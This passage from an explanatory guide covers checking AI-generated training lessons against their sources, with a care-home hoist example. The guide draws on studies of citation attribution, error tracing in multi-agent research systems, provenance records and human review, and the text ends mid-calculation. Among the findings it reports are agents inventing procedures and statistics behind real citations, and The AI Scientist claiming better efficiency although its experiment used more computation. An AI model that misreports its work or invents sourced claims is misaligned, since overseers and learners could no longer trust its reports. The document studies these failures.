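Removal tests are weakest when sources overlap, as the sources for a lesson often do. Suppose the manual gives the load limit on page 12 and again in a table on page 40. The lesson's sentence stating the limit has a probability of 88% when at least one of these pages is present and 4.7% when neither is. Removing just one page therefore changes nothing, and someone who tested each page separately but never removed both would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't used the manual.

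ContextCite does somewhat better because its random selections sometimes leave out both pages. A single copy of the fact would score 5 in log-odds, and two copies score 2.5 each. The scores shrink quickly with more copies because a copy matters only when all the others are left out. With five copies, that happens in one selection out of 16, so each copy scores about 0.3. The model may therefore have used a passage even if its score is low.

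Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their formula to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few trials and checking whether the formula predicts their results. In the two-page example, its predictions would be off by 1.25 for every combination, which would clearly signal a problem. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), which examines long documents with repeated evidence, describes the underestimate as a known weakness of removal methods.

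A more thorough alternative, the Shapley value, averages a document's effect over every order in which the documents could be added. But *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this is practical only for a few documents. It also notes that its own calculation assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic when they all answer one question. For a lesson, the simplest solution is to find every passage that contains the fact and remove them together.

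### If the source supports the claim, does reliance matter?

There is a good argument that it doesn't matter whether the model used the source it cites. Textbook authors also write down things they know and look up a reference later. If the reference supports the sentence, a reader can check it regardless of how the author learned the fact.

Wallat and colleagues disagree, because they see a citation as an explanation of where a statement came from. They propose that when a model writes from memory, it should leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. That would be more honest about the process but less helpful to learners, because nobody can look up a model's memory. A citation in a lesson is mainly there so that someone can check the claim, so whether the source supports the claim matters more than whether the model used it.

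Knowing whether the model relies on its source helps predict what it will write next. If the manufacturer lowers the hoist's limit to 120 kg, a model that doesn't rely on the manual may keep writing 150 kg. A fresh support check would catch this, but the home may skip it, assuming that updating the source has updated the lesson.

Newer models can also depart from a source that conflicts with their training. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model read official-looking documents containing such a conflicting claim and reported the claim as written in only 66.7% of cases. When it reasoned step by step first, the rate fell to 10.3%, partly because it often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. The rate is probably higher for ordinary corrections, such as a new load limit, because some of the documents concerned safety and were more likely to arouse suspicion.

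In the other case, the model is right by luck. Suppose the home has five types of hoist, and the model writes "150 kg" for all of them because that figure is common in its training data. Four of the manuals agree, and the fifth gives 120 kg. An editor who checks two of the five at random has a 60% chance of finding no error, and may conclude that the model reads the manuals. The manuals fully support the four correct claims, but that is no evidence that the fifth is correct.

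A finished lesson doesn't need a test of whether the model used its sources if someone has checked every claim against the current version of its source and will check again when a source changes. Most one-off lessons can meet that standard. A system that rewrites lessons automatically, or whose output gets only spot checks, should also be tested for whether the model uses the sources it cites.

A training department can run a simple version of this test without access to the model's internals. It copies the source set, changes 20 facts wherever they appear in the copy, generates the lesson again from that copy, and counts how many of the changes appear in the new lesson. This checks something close to a condition that Wallat and colleagues set for faithful citations but didn't test: if the relevant information in the source changes, the statement or the evidence behind it should change too.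 A model that follows the altered manual may still have taken the original 150 kg from its training, but the test shows that it will follow a correction, which is what the home needs to know.

Even if all 20 changes appear in the lesson, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The test should include facts the model probably learned in training, since it is most likely to keep the original version of those. Afterward, the department should delete the altered files and the test lesson so that staff don't see a false load limit.

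## Tracing an error to the step and source that produced it

Tracing a bad claim to its origin shows an editor what else to check and which part of the system to change. If a note-taking step dropped the condition from a safety rule, for example, it has probably dropped other conditions too, and correcting the one sentence would leave any other errors in place.

### Following a sentence backward

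Hirsch and colleagues developed a tracing method for systems in which agents pass material to one another. They applied it to Nvidia AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source deep-research systems on a widely used benchmark in May 2026. In all three, search components find and condense web pages, research agents write notes on the results, and a lead agent assembles the report.

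The method first picks out sentences in the final report that need a citation and lack full support from the sources they cite. It then tests the agent that wrote each sentence, using only the material that agent received. The test assumes this material is accurate, because any fault in it belongs to an earlier agent. A judge model, GPT-5 Mini, checks for the researchers' four types of error in five steps:

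1. Copy every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. Find the citations attached to each passage.
3. Set aside the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
4. Find the sentence's own citations.
5. If it has none, the error is *uncited output*. Otherwise, keep only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is *insufficient citations*.

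If the sentence passes, the agent did its job. The method then finds the agent that wrote each remaining passage and repeats the test there, until it finds an error or reaches a raw document.

In one case, an AI-Q research agent invented a procedure for scheduling changes in the size of a group of servers, including some of its commands, and cited official documentation that doesn't contain it. The lead agent condensed this into a vaguer sentence and kept the citation. That sentence passed because it matched the lead agent's notes, and only the test of the research agent exposed the invention. The vaguer wording also made the problem harder to notice in the finished report.

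### Where the errors began

On 20 research questions, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The researchers also sampled up to ten sentences per question from each kind of agent, whether or not the final report used them. The table shows the share of these sentences that had an error.

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting snippets from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
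| Summarizing one page | None | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarizing several search results together | 62.0% | None | None |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting the report (separate agent) | None | 61.6% | None |
| Assembling the final report (lead agent) | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made few errors, while AI-Q's summaries of just three search results were wrong more than half the time. The systems use different models for these tasks, so the number of pages may not explain the whole difference.

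AI-Q's lead agent made errors less than half as often as its research agents, yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with it. One reason is that the lead agent writes the final report, so all its errors reach the reader, while many of the research agents' faulty notes go unused. About 41 of every 100 report sentences that needed a citation failed the recall test. If 84.7% of those failures began with the lead agent, it caused about 35 failures per 100 sentences, close to its separately measured error rate of 31%, which is low only compared with the other agents' rates.

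The method also stops at the first error it finds. If a research agent invents a fact and the lead agent then drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the lead agent. The 84.7% may therefore hide some faults that began earlier.

In MS-Agent, 52.6% of the final errors began with the lead agent and the rest with the agent that drafts the report. In TrajectoryKit, all the final errors began with the lead agent, which was also the system's least reliable agent.

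The systems also made different types of error. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the final errors in AI-Q, 11% in MS-Agent and 95% in TrajectoryKit, the system that kept attaching invented statistics to real sources. Most of the remaining errors were citation faults.

Hirsch and colleagues suspect that weaker models hallucinate more. TrajectoryKit runs a small open model at every stage, while the other two systems give their lead agents much stronger models. But the researchers didn't swap models within one system, so other design differences could be responsible.

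### Two fixes, and how far to trust the traces

Based on the results, the researchers separately tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the research agents' notes with snippets from the pages they cited. The other added "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the lead agent's prompt.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
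| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Report quality hardly changed. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so chance could account for some of the five-point gains.

The instruction to cite everything cut uncited sentences from 48% of the lead agent's errors to 13%. But citation faults of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so other citation faults, such as incomplete citations, must have made up a larger share than before. Telling a model to cite everything seems to produce more citations without ensuring they are the right ones.

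Annotators classified 50 sentences from AI-Q by hand to validate the method. The method gave the same label for 76% of them and picked the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. Long traces are less certain because each handover is another chance to follow the wrong passage. If every handover had a 75% chance of being right and mistakes were independent, a trace through three of them would be right only 42% of the time. An editor should therefore check the result by reading the passages at the step it identifies.

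### What a provenance record must hold

This kind of tracing is possible only if the system has kept each agent's inputs and outputs, so it can't be done with a tool that shows only the finished text. Hirsch and colleagues had to write separate software to extract these records from each system's logs. They also used the saved copies of web pages, because downloading a page again can return a changed version or a paywall.

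A *provenance record* is a log that links each claim to its supporting passages, source versions, processing steps and edits. Rasheed and colleagues argue that an ordinary activity log isn't enough, because it lists searches and actions without showing which passage supports which claim. They describe how The AI Scientist, an automated research system, reported better training efficiency although its experiment had used 23% more computation. The logs recorded what had run but not why the system had called the result efficient, and evaluators spent hours trying to reconstruct what had happened.

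Their alternative is a graph that connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each source is recorded with an identifier, an address, an excerpt and a timestamp. Each reasoning step is recorded with the model and the type of inference, and each claim with its exact wording and its place in the text. Labels on the links show whether one item supports, contradicts or refines another, or is a prerequisite for it.

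For the care-home lesson, the record for one claim might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and places used | C-057, "One carer may operate the hoist if the resident can sit unaided"; lesson version 2, slide 9, quiz question 4 | Finding every copy |
| Source passage | SRC-01, revision 3, p. 18, with the exact words | Repeating the support check |
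| Conflicting passage | Handbook, p. 9: two carers at all times | Seeing what the editor had to resolve |
| Text after each step | Extracted passage, note, draft, slide | Testing each step against its input |
| Model and instructions | Name, version and prompt for each step | Finding other work by a faulty step |
| Claims that depend on it | C-058, on staffing the night shift | Finding indirect effects |
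| Human edits | Who changed or approved the wording, and when | Separating a person's error from a model's |

Published systems already keep some of these details. The design in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) lets an auditor look up the evidence for a claim, the model version that drafted it and the person who approved or changed it. The medical system in *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) keeps the records of all supporting papers when it merges duplicate claims. Without those records, removing one paper could make a claim look unsupported even if three others still back it.

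Source versions are often missing. *MemShift* (2026) compares three formats for moving an AI system's stored memories between tools and finds that only one can record the version of a source document. That field is optional, and the format has no rule for what to do when the source changes. A care home using such a format could know that a claim came from the hoist manual without knowing which revision.

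The record should also distinguish what supports an output from what influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, gives the example of a false memory that causes an action but supports nothing. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) recommends tracking separately which documents a system retrieved, which it cited and which changed its answer. Context attribution can help estimate which documents changed the answer.

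Provenance records can also contain mistakes. In the financial system described in *Auditable by Construction* (2026), the first audit found that later evidence could overwrite a citation identifier shared by several records. A trail could therefore look complete but lead to the wrong evidence, so the developers corrected the design. *LEDGER* (2026) presents a tool that builds a graph of claims and evidence from an agent's session. Its developers treat the graph as an aid to auditing rather than a source of truth, and keep the original records visible so that reviewers can check the graph against them.

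Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easy a text is to audit:

- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims with a complete trail to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations whose source supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the text reports.
- *Audit effort* is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

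Suppose the care-home lesson makes 200 claims, each with one citation. If 190 of the claims have complete trails, coverage is 95%. If 170 of the citations support their claims, soundness is 85%. If the sources conflict on two points and the lesson mentions only one of those conflicts, contradiction transparency is 50%. A department that measured only coverage would miss the 15% of citations that don't support their claims.

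These measures are a proposal, which Rasheed and colleagues illustrate with an example but don't test in a trial. Wang and colleagues also found no benchmark in their catalog that tests the whole chain from source to output, so it isn't yet clear how well such records work in practice.

### From a slide back to the manual

Suppose a system of several agents wrote the care-home lesson, and slide 9 tells staff that one carer can operate the hoist. A physiotherapist points out that this is unsafe for some residents. The editor opens the record and compares each version with the one before it:

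| Step | Text | Compared with its input |
|---|---|---|
| Slide | "One carer can operate the hoist" | Matches the draft |
| Draft | "One carer can operate it (manual, p. 18)" | Matches the notes |
| Notes | "Hoist: single carer OK (manual, p. 18)" | The condition is missing |
| Extracted passage | "A single carer may operate the hoist if the resident can sit unaided" | Matches the manual |

The error began in the notes. Under Hirsch and colleagues' method, it would count as a hallucination because the extracted passage supports only part of the note. If the editor corrected only the slide, the mistake would remain in the draft and return the next time someone made slides. The editor should also search the extracted passages for words such as "if", "unless" and "only", and check whether the notes kept those conditions.

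Other errors start in the source itself or in the drafting model. If a slide gives the wrong load limit, 250 kg, the editor may find that every step matches its input back to the handbook, which contains a misprint. If a slide tells staff to check slings every 14 days, the editor may find that the interval first appears in the draft and that nothing the drafting agent received mentions it. That figure did not come from the supplied documents and probably came from the model's training.

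### Looking for the origin in training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's entire training data for word-for-word matches with its output. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The largest model in the paper was trained on 3.2 billion documents.

The tool finds the longest stretches of the output that appear in the training data and keeps those that are long or contain unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response because the tool searches a presorted index. In one example, it matched a sentence about Seattle's Space Needle to web pages containing the same words, so a user could open those pages and judge their reliability.

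Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output or that it supports the claim. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes trying the tool on a model-written biography of himself that gave the wrong employer. The tool matched stock phrases, such as one describing someone as a software engineer and entrepreneur, to documents unrelated to him.

The tool can also miss a real source if the model has changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool did poorly on code passages longer than 15 tokens after the researchers renamed items in the code, because each new name interrupts the match. Paraphrasing a fact would probably cause the same problem. The phrase "every 14 days," by contrast, is so common that a match would reveal almost nothing about its source.

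*Influence functions* don't depend on matching words. They estimate how a model's output would change if its developers had trained it without a particular document:

influence of a document on a claim = g(claim) × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Here *g* is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect its error on that text. *H* describes how the slope of the training error changes as the parameters change. The score is high when learning from the document would make the claim more likely. Calculating *H* exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers use approximations.

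In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether these influence scores find the right documents. They trained small models on a full set of texts, then trained matching models without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For facts that only the models trained on the full set had learned, on average at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both parts in one collection of texts, and at most 26% in the other, which came from Wikipedia. With one method on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one part.

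A fact may not have a single origin. For facts that appeared often enough in Wikipedia, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The models may have learned from hints in many texts, or used general patterns to choose among the possible answers. These models were tiny by current standards, so the rates may not apply to larger ones.

Influence estimates may be more useful for studying broad kinds of training material. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that sampled about 5.7 million training documents and grouped their influence scores into 576 categories. Olmo 3's answers on a test of social reasoning depended unusually heavily on stories and writing about personal relationships. When the researchers made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, its score fell further than when they made it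 unlearn random ones from the same category. Such results help explain an ability, but they wouldn't identify the page behind a wrong sling interval.

Both methods require access to the training data, and influence functions also require the model's weights. Willison names Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as other models with open training data. Many models have downloadable weights but private training data. For closed commercial models, only the developer can normally run these searches.

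An editor rarely needs them, because a figure with no support in the sources has to go, wherever the model learned it.

### Correcting everything the error touched

After finding an error's origin, the editor has to find everything else that depends on it. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) tested how hard this can be. A Claude model built a database from 300 cancer-research abstracts, including 61 that journals had retracted. The database held facts taken directly from the abstracts, links inferred from those facts, and summaries of related topics.

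With the retracted material still in place, 32.2% of test searches returned material that should have been removed. Deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted abstracts lowered this to 28.0%, because most of that material was in the inferred links and summaries.

Choudhary addressed this by having the model write a "receipt" for each item, listing alternative sets of evidence that are each enough to support it. If a source is withdrawn, software keeps the item only if at least one set is still complete. This failed for summaries when the system stored a single receipt for the whole text, because evidence for one sentence could keep every other sentence. In two tests, about two thirds of these receipts were wrong, nearly always because they kept outdated content. With a separate receipt for each sentence, all were right in one test and 88% in the other.

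The tests involved few summaries, and they measured whether the model would still write an item from the remaining evidence, not whether that evidence supports the item. But the result is a good reason to record sources for each claim. If a lesson has only a reading list at the end, an editor can't tell which sentences to change.

Changing only the affected claims is usually safer than regenerating everything from the corrected sources. When Choudhary built the database twice from the same 300 abstracts, the two versions differed in 29,475 items. Leaving out the retracted abstracts changed only 6,248 items. A regenerated lesson would probably differ in many places unrelated to the correction, and someone would have to check it all again.

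If the manufacturer lowers the hoist's load limit to 120 kg, the care home could respond this way:

1. Withdraw the affected lessons, or put a warning on them, before starting the corrections.
2. Use the source register to find the passage, then list every claim in every lesson that rests on it.
3. Follow the dependencies. The statement that a resident must weigh less than 150 kg has to change, and so do any quiz answers based on it.
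4. Search all the lessons for "150 kg" in case the record is incomplete.
5. Correct and check the claims, then remake the slides, translations and audio from the corrected lesson.
6. Reissue each lesson with a new version number and a note of what changed.

A simple search finds only the claims that cite the manual directly. In tests in *Grounded Continuation* (2026), following the whole chain of dependencies also found indirect dependents that one-step searches missed. However, the researchers had supplied the correct dependencies, and a real record may have gaps.

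If a processing step caused the error, the home can't identify the other affected claims by their source. It would need to recheck everything the faulty note-taking step produced with the same model and instructions, including notes on other documents.

### Whether corrections reach people

The closest evidence on whether corrections work comes from academic publishing, where the readers are researchers rather than learners. It isn't encouraging.

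In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly assigned nearly 16,000 retracted articles to two groups. In early 2024, they sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited articles in one group and none about articles in the other. The two groups had similar citation rates in the follow-up year, with no statistically significant difference. Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6% had been unaware of any of the retractions in their email. The original notices had not reached most of these people, though authors who already knew may have been less likely to reply.

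Telling people about an error also doesn't ensure that they correct their work. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues contacted the people who wrote 86 medical reviews and guidelines that had relied on retracted trials. They judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of about half the publications they identified. They received replies about 44 publications, but only nine had corrections a year later. Writing to three authors instead of one brought more replies but no more corrections.

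Journals can also be slow to flag suspect sources. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a study that found journals took an average of five years to publish a notice about suspect clinical trials. Retractions and other warnings had little effect on how often researchers cited the trials.

These studies measure citations and published corrections, not what people believe, and an author may cite a retracted paper to criticize it. A care home also has more control than a journal, because it employs its learners and can require them to respond. But the results suggest quietly replacing the file, or sending one general email, may not be enough.

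Avenell and colleagues recommend marking affected publications until their authors resolve the problem, so the home should put the warning on the lesson first. It should then contact everyone who took the old version and tell them the old limit, the new limit and what to do differently. A short question, such as whether the hoist can lift a 130 kg resident, would show who has understood the change. Some people may have got the audio or slides from a colleague and not be on the list, so every slide and recording should include a version number and the address of the current lesson.

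## Human review before release

It is best to catch errors before anyone takes a lesson, because corrections often fail to reach people who have already learned the wrong thing. Developers of lesson generators usually promise that a person will check the output. How useful the check is depends on what the reviewer looks at, how long they have, and how likely they are to notice a mistake.

### What one educator changed

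Kumoi and colleagues kept the full records of two lessons made with their system, including the model's raw output, the educator's instructions and the version that high school students saw. The educator gave twelve revision instructions over five rounds and also edited the files directly. The researchers afterward sorted the changes into seven criteria:

| Criterion | Example from the two lessons |
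|---|---|
| Completeness | The model stopped mid-sentence in the second of five chapters |
| Technical viability | Diagrams did not display in the slide software |
| Accuracy and internal consistency | A worked example contradicted itself |
| Provenance | The model defined a policy term without giving the official definition or its government source |
| Fit to delivery mode | The narration told students to discuss in pairs, which the video could not support |
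| Fit to the learner | The section on cognitive bias needed everyday examples |
| Audio continuity | Some slides reintroduced a topic that the previous slide had just announced |

Only accuracy and provenance bear directly on whether a lesson is faithful to its sources. An educator could improve the lesson on the other five without opening a source.

The worked example was about choosing where to buy a drink. The model's draft required the shop to be within a ten-minute walk and described all four shops as meeting that condition. But its comparison table put one shop fifteen minutes away, and its narration gave that distance as the reason for rejecting the shop. The educator changed the distance to ten minutes and gave a different reason for the rejection that fitted the table. A claim-by-claim check would probably have missed the problem, because each statement was plausible by itself and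 an invented example has no source to compare it with. To find it, someone had to read the whole example and follow the reasoning.

Kumoi and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is limited. They made the lessons themselves, and nobody independently audited the material for errors the review had missed. The twelve instructions reflect only what the educator noticed, so the two lessons may have contained many more errors.

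Medicine offers better evidence that human review removes errors. *For the record*, a review article on machine-drafted clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a clinician checking a note may remember the appointment, while someone reviewing a lesson may never have read its sources. According to the article, omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

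### Who carries the burden of checking

If nobody checks a generated lesson before release, the learner has to. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) use the term *judgement burden* for the expertise and effort a learner needs to tell usable AI output from unusable output before learning from it. The burden grows when output quality varies, and it is heaviest for weaker students, who tend to lack the knowledge, time and confidence to check.

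Dang and Nguyen, of King's College London, studied a compulsory first-year economics course at a UK university. In 2024/25, the lecturer used NotebookLM to make podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides with quizzes for the macroeconomics half of the course. A graduate teaching assistant whom the students knew by name checked all the materials against the course documents. The assistant checked definitions, terminology, diagrams and the level of the examples, and made sure the documents supported the quiz answers. If a section was vague or did not match the course, the assistant revised the prompt or regenerated the section.

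Students saw the label "AI-generated and academically verified". The microeconomics half had no comparable materials, and neither half had any the year before. The average marks were:

| Half of the course | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microeconomics (no AI materials) | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Macroeconomics (checked AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |

The researchers used the change in microeconomics marks to estimate how macroeconomics marks would have changed without the new materials. The estimated gain is 0.73 − (−1.61), or 2.34 marks out of 50. More than two thirds of it comes from the fall in microeconomics marks, so the estimate depends on the assumption that macroeconomics marks would otherwise have fallen by the same amount. The researchers could not test this because they had only one earlier year of data. Students may also have moved revision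 time from microeconomics to macroeconomics, which could have raised macroeconomics marks and lowered microeconomics marks.

About three quarters of the average gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth of students. The number of students scoring below 30, the boundary for an upper-second-class grade, fell from 20 to 9 in macroeconomics and rose from 6 to 16 in microeconomics. The difference between these two changes is 21 students in a year group of 85, or 24.7 percentage points.

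The difference at the grade boundary is more robust than the average gain. When the researchers removed the five students with the lowest macroeconomics marks in 2023/24, the average gain shrank to 1.56 marks and was no longer statistically significant, but the difference at the grade boundary was still 20.7 points.

The study's most important limit is that no group received unchecked AI material. Weaker students may have benefited from the podcasts or from practising with quizzes, and might have gained just as much if nobody had checked the material. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge this and propose giving checked and unchecked versions of the same material to randomly chosen groups. The judgement burden is a reasonable explanation, but the study did not test it. The study also didn't measure how many errors the assistant removed or missed.

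The assistant estimated that making and checking each week's materials took about 30 minutes, or 2.5 hours over five weeks. Each set included a ten-minute podcast, which left little time to do more than listen to it and read the rest once. Someone who teaches from the same slides every week may be able to catch errors at that speed, but a reviewer with 12 unfamiliar documents about hoists probably can't.

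In informal interviews and feedback from 36 students, several said the assistant's name had reassured them. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). Others said they still questioned the material. The researchers warn that a label can stay in use after reviewers have become careless, for example when the material grows faster than the time available to review it. They recommend recording who checked what, and when.

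### Aila and its automatic evaluator

One teaching assistant can read five weeks of material for a single course, but a national service produces far more than that. Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that provides free lessons for schools, divides the checking between teachers and software in its lesson-planning tool, Aila. *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)* describes how teachers build a lesson through a chat and approve each section as they go. They can also base the lesson on an existing Oak one, which Oak reports makes the result more accurate.

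The software part of the review is a judge model, an AI model that scores lessons. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to score 4,985 Aila lessons on 24 criteria. The lessons often scored badly on whether the wrong options in a multiple-choice question were close enough to the right one to make pupils think. To examine this criterion, Oak teachers rated 311 questions on it and explained their ratings.

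The judge was too strict, scoring 75% of the questions lower than the teacher did. To bring its scores closer to the teachers', the researchers grouped the teachers' reasons into themes and added these to the judge's prompt, with examples. The most common complaint was that the wrong options had the opposite tone to the right one. In *Improving Quality and Safety in AI-Generated Lessons*, Clark, Henkel and colleagues give the example of a question asking for a positive effect of multinational food companies. One option was "Creating jobs in developing countries" and the other three were all harmful, so a pupil could answer correctly without knowing anything about the subject.

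With the new prompt, the judge gave the same score as the teacher for 27% of questions, up from 19%, and came within one point for 61%, up from 50%. A version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily rose from 0.17 to 0.32, which is still low. The improvement may be overstated, because the researchers tested the new prompt on the same 311 questions that the teachers' reasons came from. Only one teacher rated each question, so nobody knows how closely two teachers would have agreed.

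The method is still worth copying. When a reviewer rejects a claim, a training department can record the reason, add the common reasons to its checker's prompt, and test the new prompt on claims it hasn't used before.

Aila's 24 criteria include whether quiz answers are factual and whether the lesson is internally consistent, but none covers whether a cited source supports a claim. A lesson could therefore score well even if it cited the wrong document for a load limit.

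### What the Aila trial measured

The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend…* reports a randomized trial in 86 schools. For ten weeks in autumn 2025, teachers of children aged 7 to 11 either used Aila or avoided it, and both groups could use other AI tools. The Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation, roughly 49 minutes less than the other group's 3.3 hours.

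That is surprisingly large, because the teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week. If every lesson took equally long to prepare, those lessons would account for about 14 minutes of the 3.3 hours, so even eliminating that work wouldn't save 49 minutes. Teachers may have kept Aila for lessons they had to plan from scratch, which take longer. The foundation gives the finding a high security rating, and teachers who used Aila more saved more time, but the 49 minutes may not all come from the lessons Aila helped to write.

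The Aila group's resources were no worse than the other group's. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *New trial will find out if Oak's AI-powered lesson planning tool…*, the plan was for an independent panel to judge quality without knowing who had used Aila. That makes favoritism less likely, but the trial rated the resources' quality, not their fidelity to sources. A clear, well-organized worksheet could contain an invented statistic and still get a high rating. The same could happen with the ratings of Learn Your Way. The result is also weak evidence about Aila's unedited output, because many teachers adapted it before using it in class.

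Newer teachers and those less confident in their subject or teaching knowledge benefited most. They may also find it hardest to notice a factual error, so a school that gives them Aila should consider who else will read the lessons. The foundation stresses that teachers still need to check what AI tools produce.

### Citations make a text look checked

A lesson with a citation after every sentence looks as if somebody has already checked it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants got links to relevant pages, while others got links chosen at random from other people's questions.

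Citations raised people's trust in answers even when the citations were random, though random citations raised it less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. A check meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so participants probably read the cited pages even less often. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may have removed the trust gained from having citations, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to look.

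Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read Google's AI-generated answers on nine topics, such as vaccines and gun control. Adding references made people trust the answers more and more willing to share them, whether the links were valid, broken or invented. Only Ding and colleagues found that the kind of link mattered, perhaps because their random links may have looked out of place, while invented links can seem to fit the topic.

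People who trusted the answers more spent less time evaluating them. But people who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none. So citations give readers a way to check the answers, but also a reason to feel they don't need to.

Neither experiment tested professional reviewers or measured how well people found errors. Still, a reviewer shouldn't treat the number of citations in a lesson as a sign of quality. Removing the lesson's 30 unsupported claims may not change how much the care home's staff trust it.

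### Expert reviewers can follow a wrong verdict

Expertise only partly protects people from trusting a machine too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

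When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

The product was simulated, and reading a mammogram is very different from comparing a sentence with a manual, so these percentages can't predict how well a lesson's reviewers will do. But a checker that passes a bad claim also gives the reviewer a wrong suggestion. A reviewer who sees "supported" beside "One carer can operate the hoist" may read the manual less carefully and miss the condition.

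An AI reviewer can also accept drafts too readily. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model checked AI-written drafts about companies' financial statements and could look up one line of a statement at a time. It caught none of the defective drafts with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In a separate test, the model made about seven fewer look-ups when it was told that the error rate was 3%, though it was really 30%. The paper draws no direct conclusions about people, but its results are a good reason not to tell a model that a draft has already passed review.

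For the care home, the safest approach is to hide the checking software's verdicts at first so that they don't influence the reviewer's own. The reviewer gets flagged and passed claims in random order, reads the source for each, and records a verdict before seeing the software's verdict and reason as a second opinion. If the two verdicts disagree, the reviewer reads the passage again.

### Putting the passage beside the claim

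People catch more errors when the evidence is easy to see. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), an experiment with 560 people, participants rated invented content as less accurate when they had search results to compare it with. This held whether the system supplied the results or participants searched for themselves.

A link to a document is less useful than the relevant passage. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) notes that the citations in ChatGPT and NotebookLM link to the source material but don't show which statements are most likely to be wrong. Users still have to judge whether the source supports the text.

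Even the right passage can be hard to use if it is long. The eight people who tested a tool in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) had trouble interpreting long passages. One said it helped a lot to highlight the relevant sentences and show which part of the answer each one supported. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents an interface that splits an answer into claims and matches each one with evidence from the source papers.

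Highlighting can also draw attention to doubtful parts of a text. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that people relied too heavily on wrong answers from a model, and color-coded highlighting helped them detect the errors. This is a reason to show the reviewer the checker's opinion after they record a verdict, rather than hide it altogether.

A simple review screen for the care home would show the claim, the exact quotation, the paragraph around it and a link to the full page. The surrounding paragraph matters because it may contain a condition that the quotation leaves out. If the claim combines two sources, the screen should show both passages.

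### How many claims to check

The automatic check flagged 41 of the care home's claims and passed 159. Six of the passed claims are bad, but the home doesn't know that. It could reasonably check all 41 flagged claims and a random 30 of those that passed.

The sample misses all 6 bad claims only if every one of them is among the 129 passed claims that nobody checks. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

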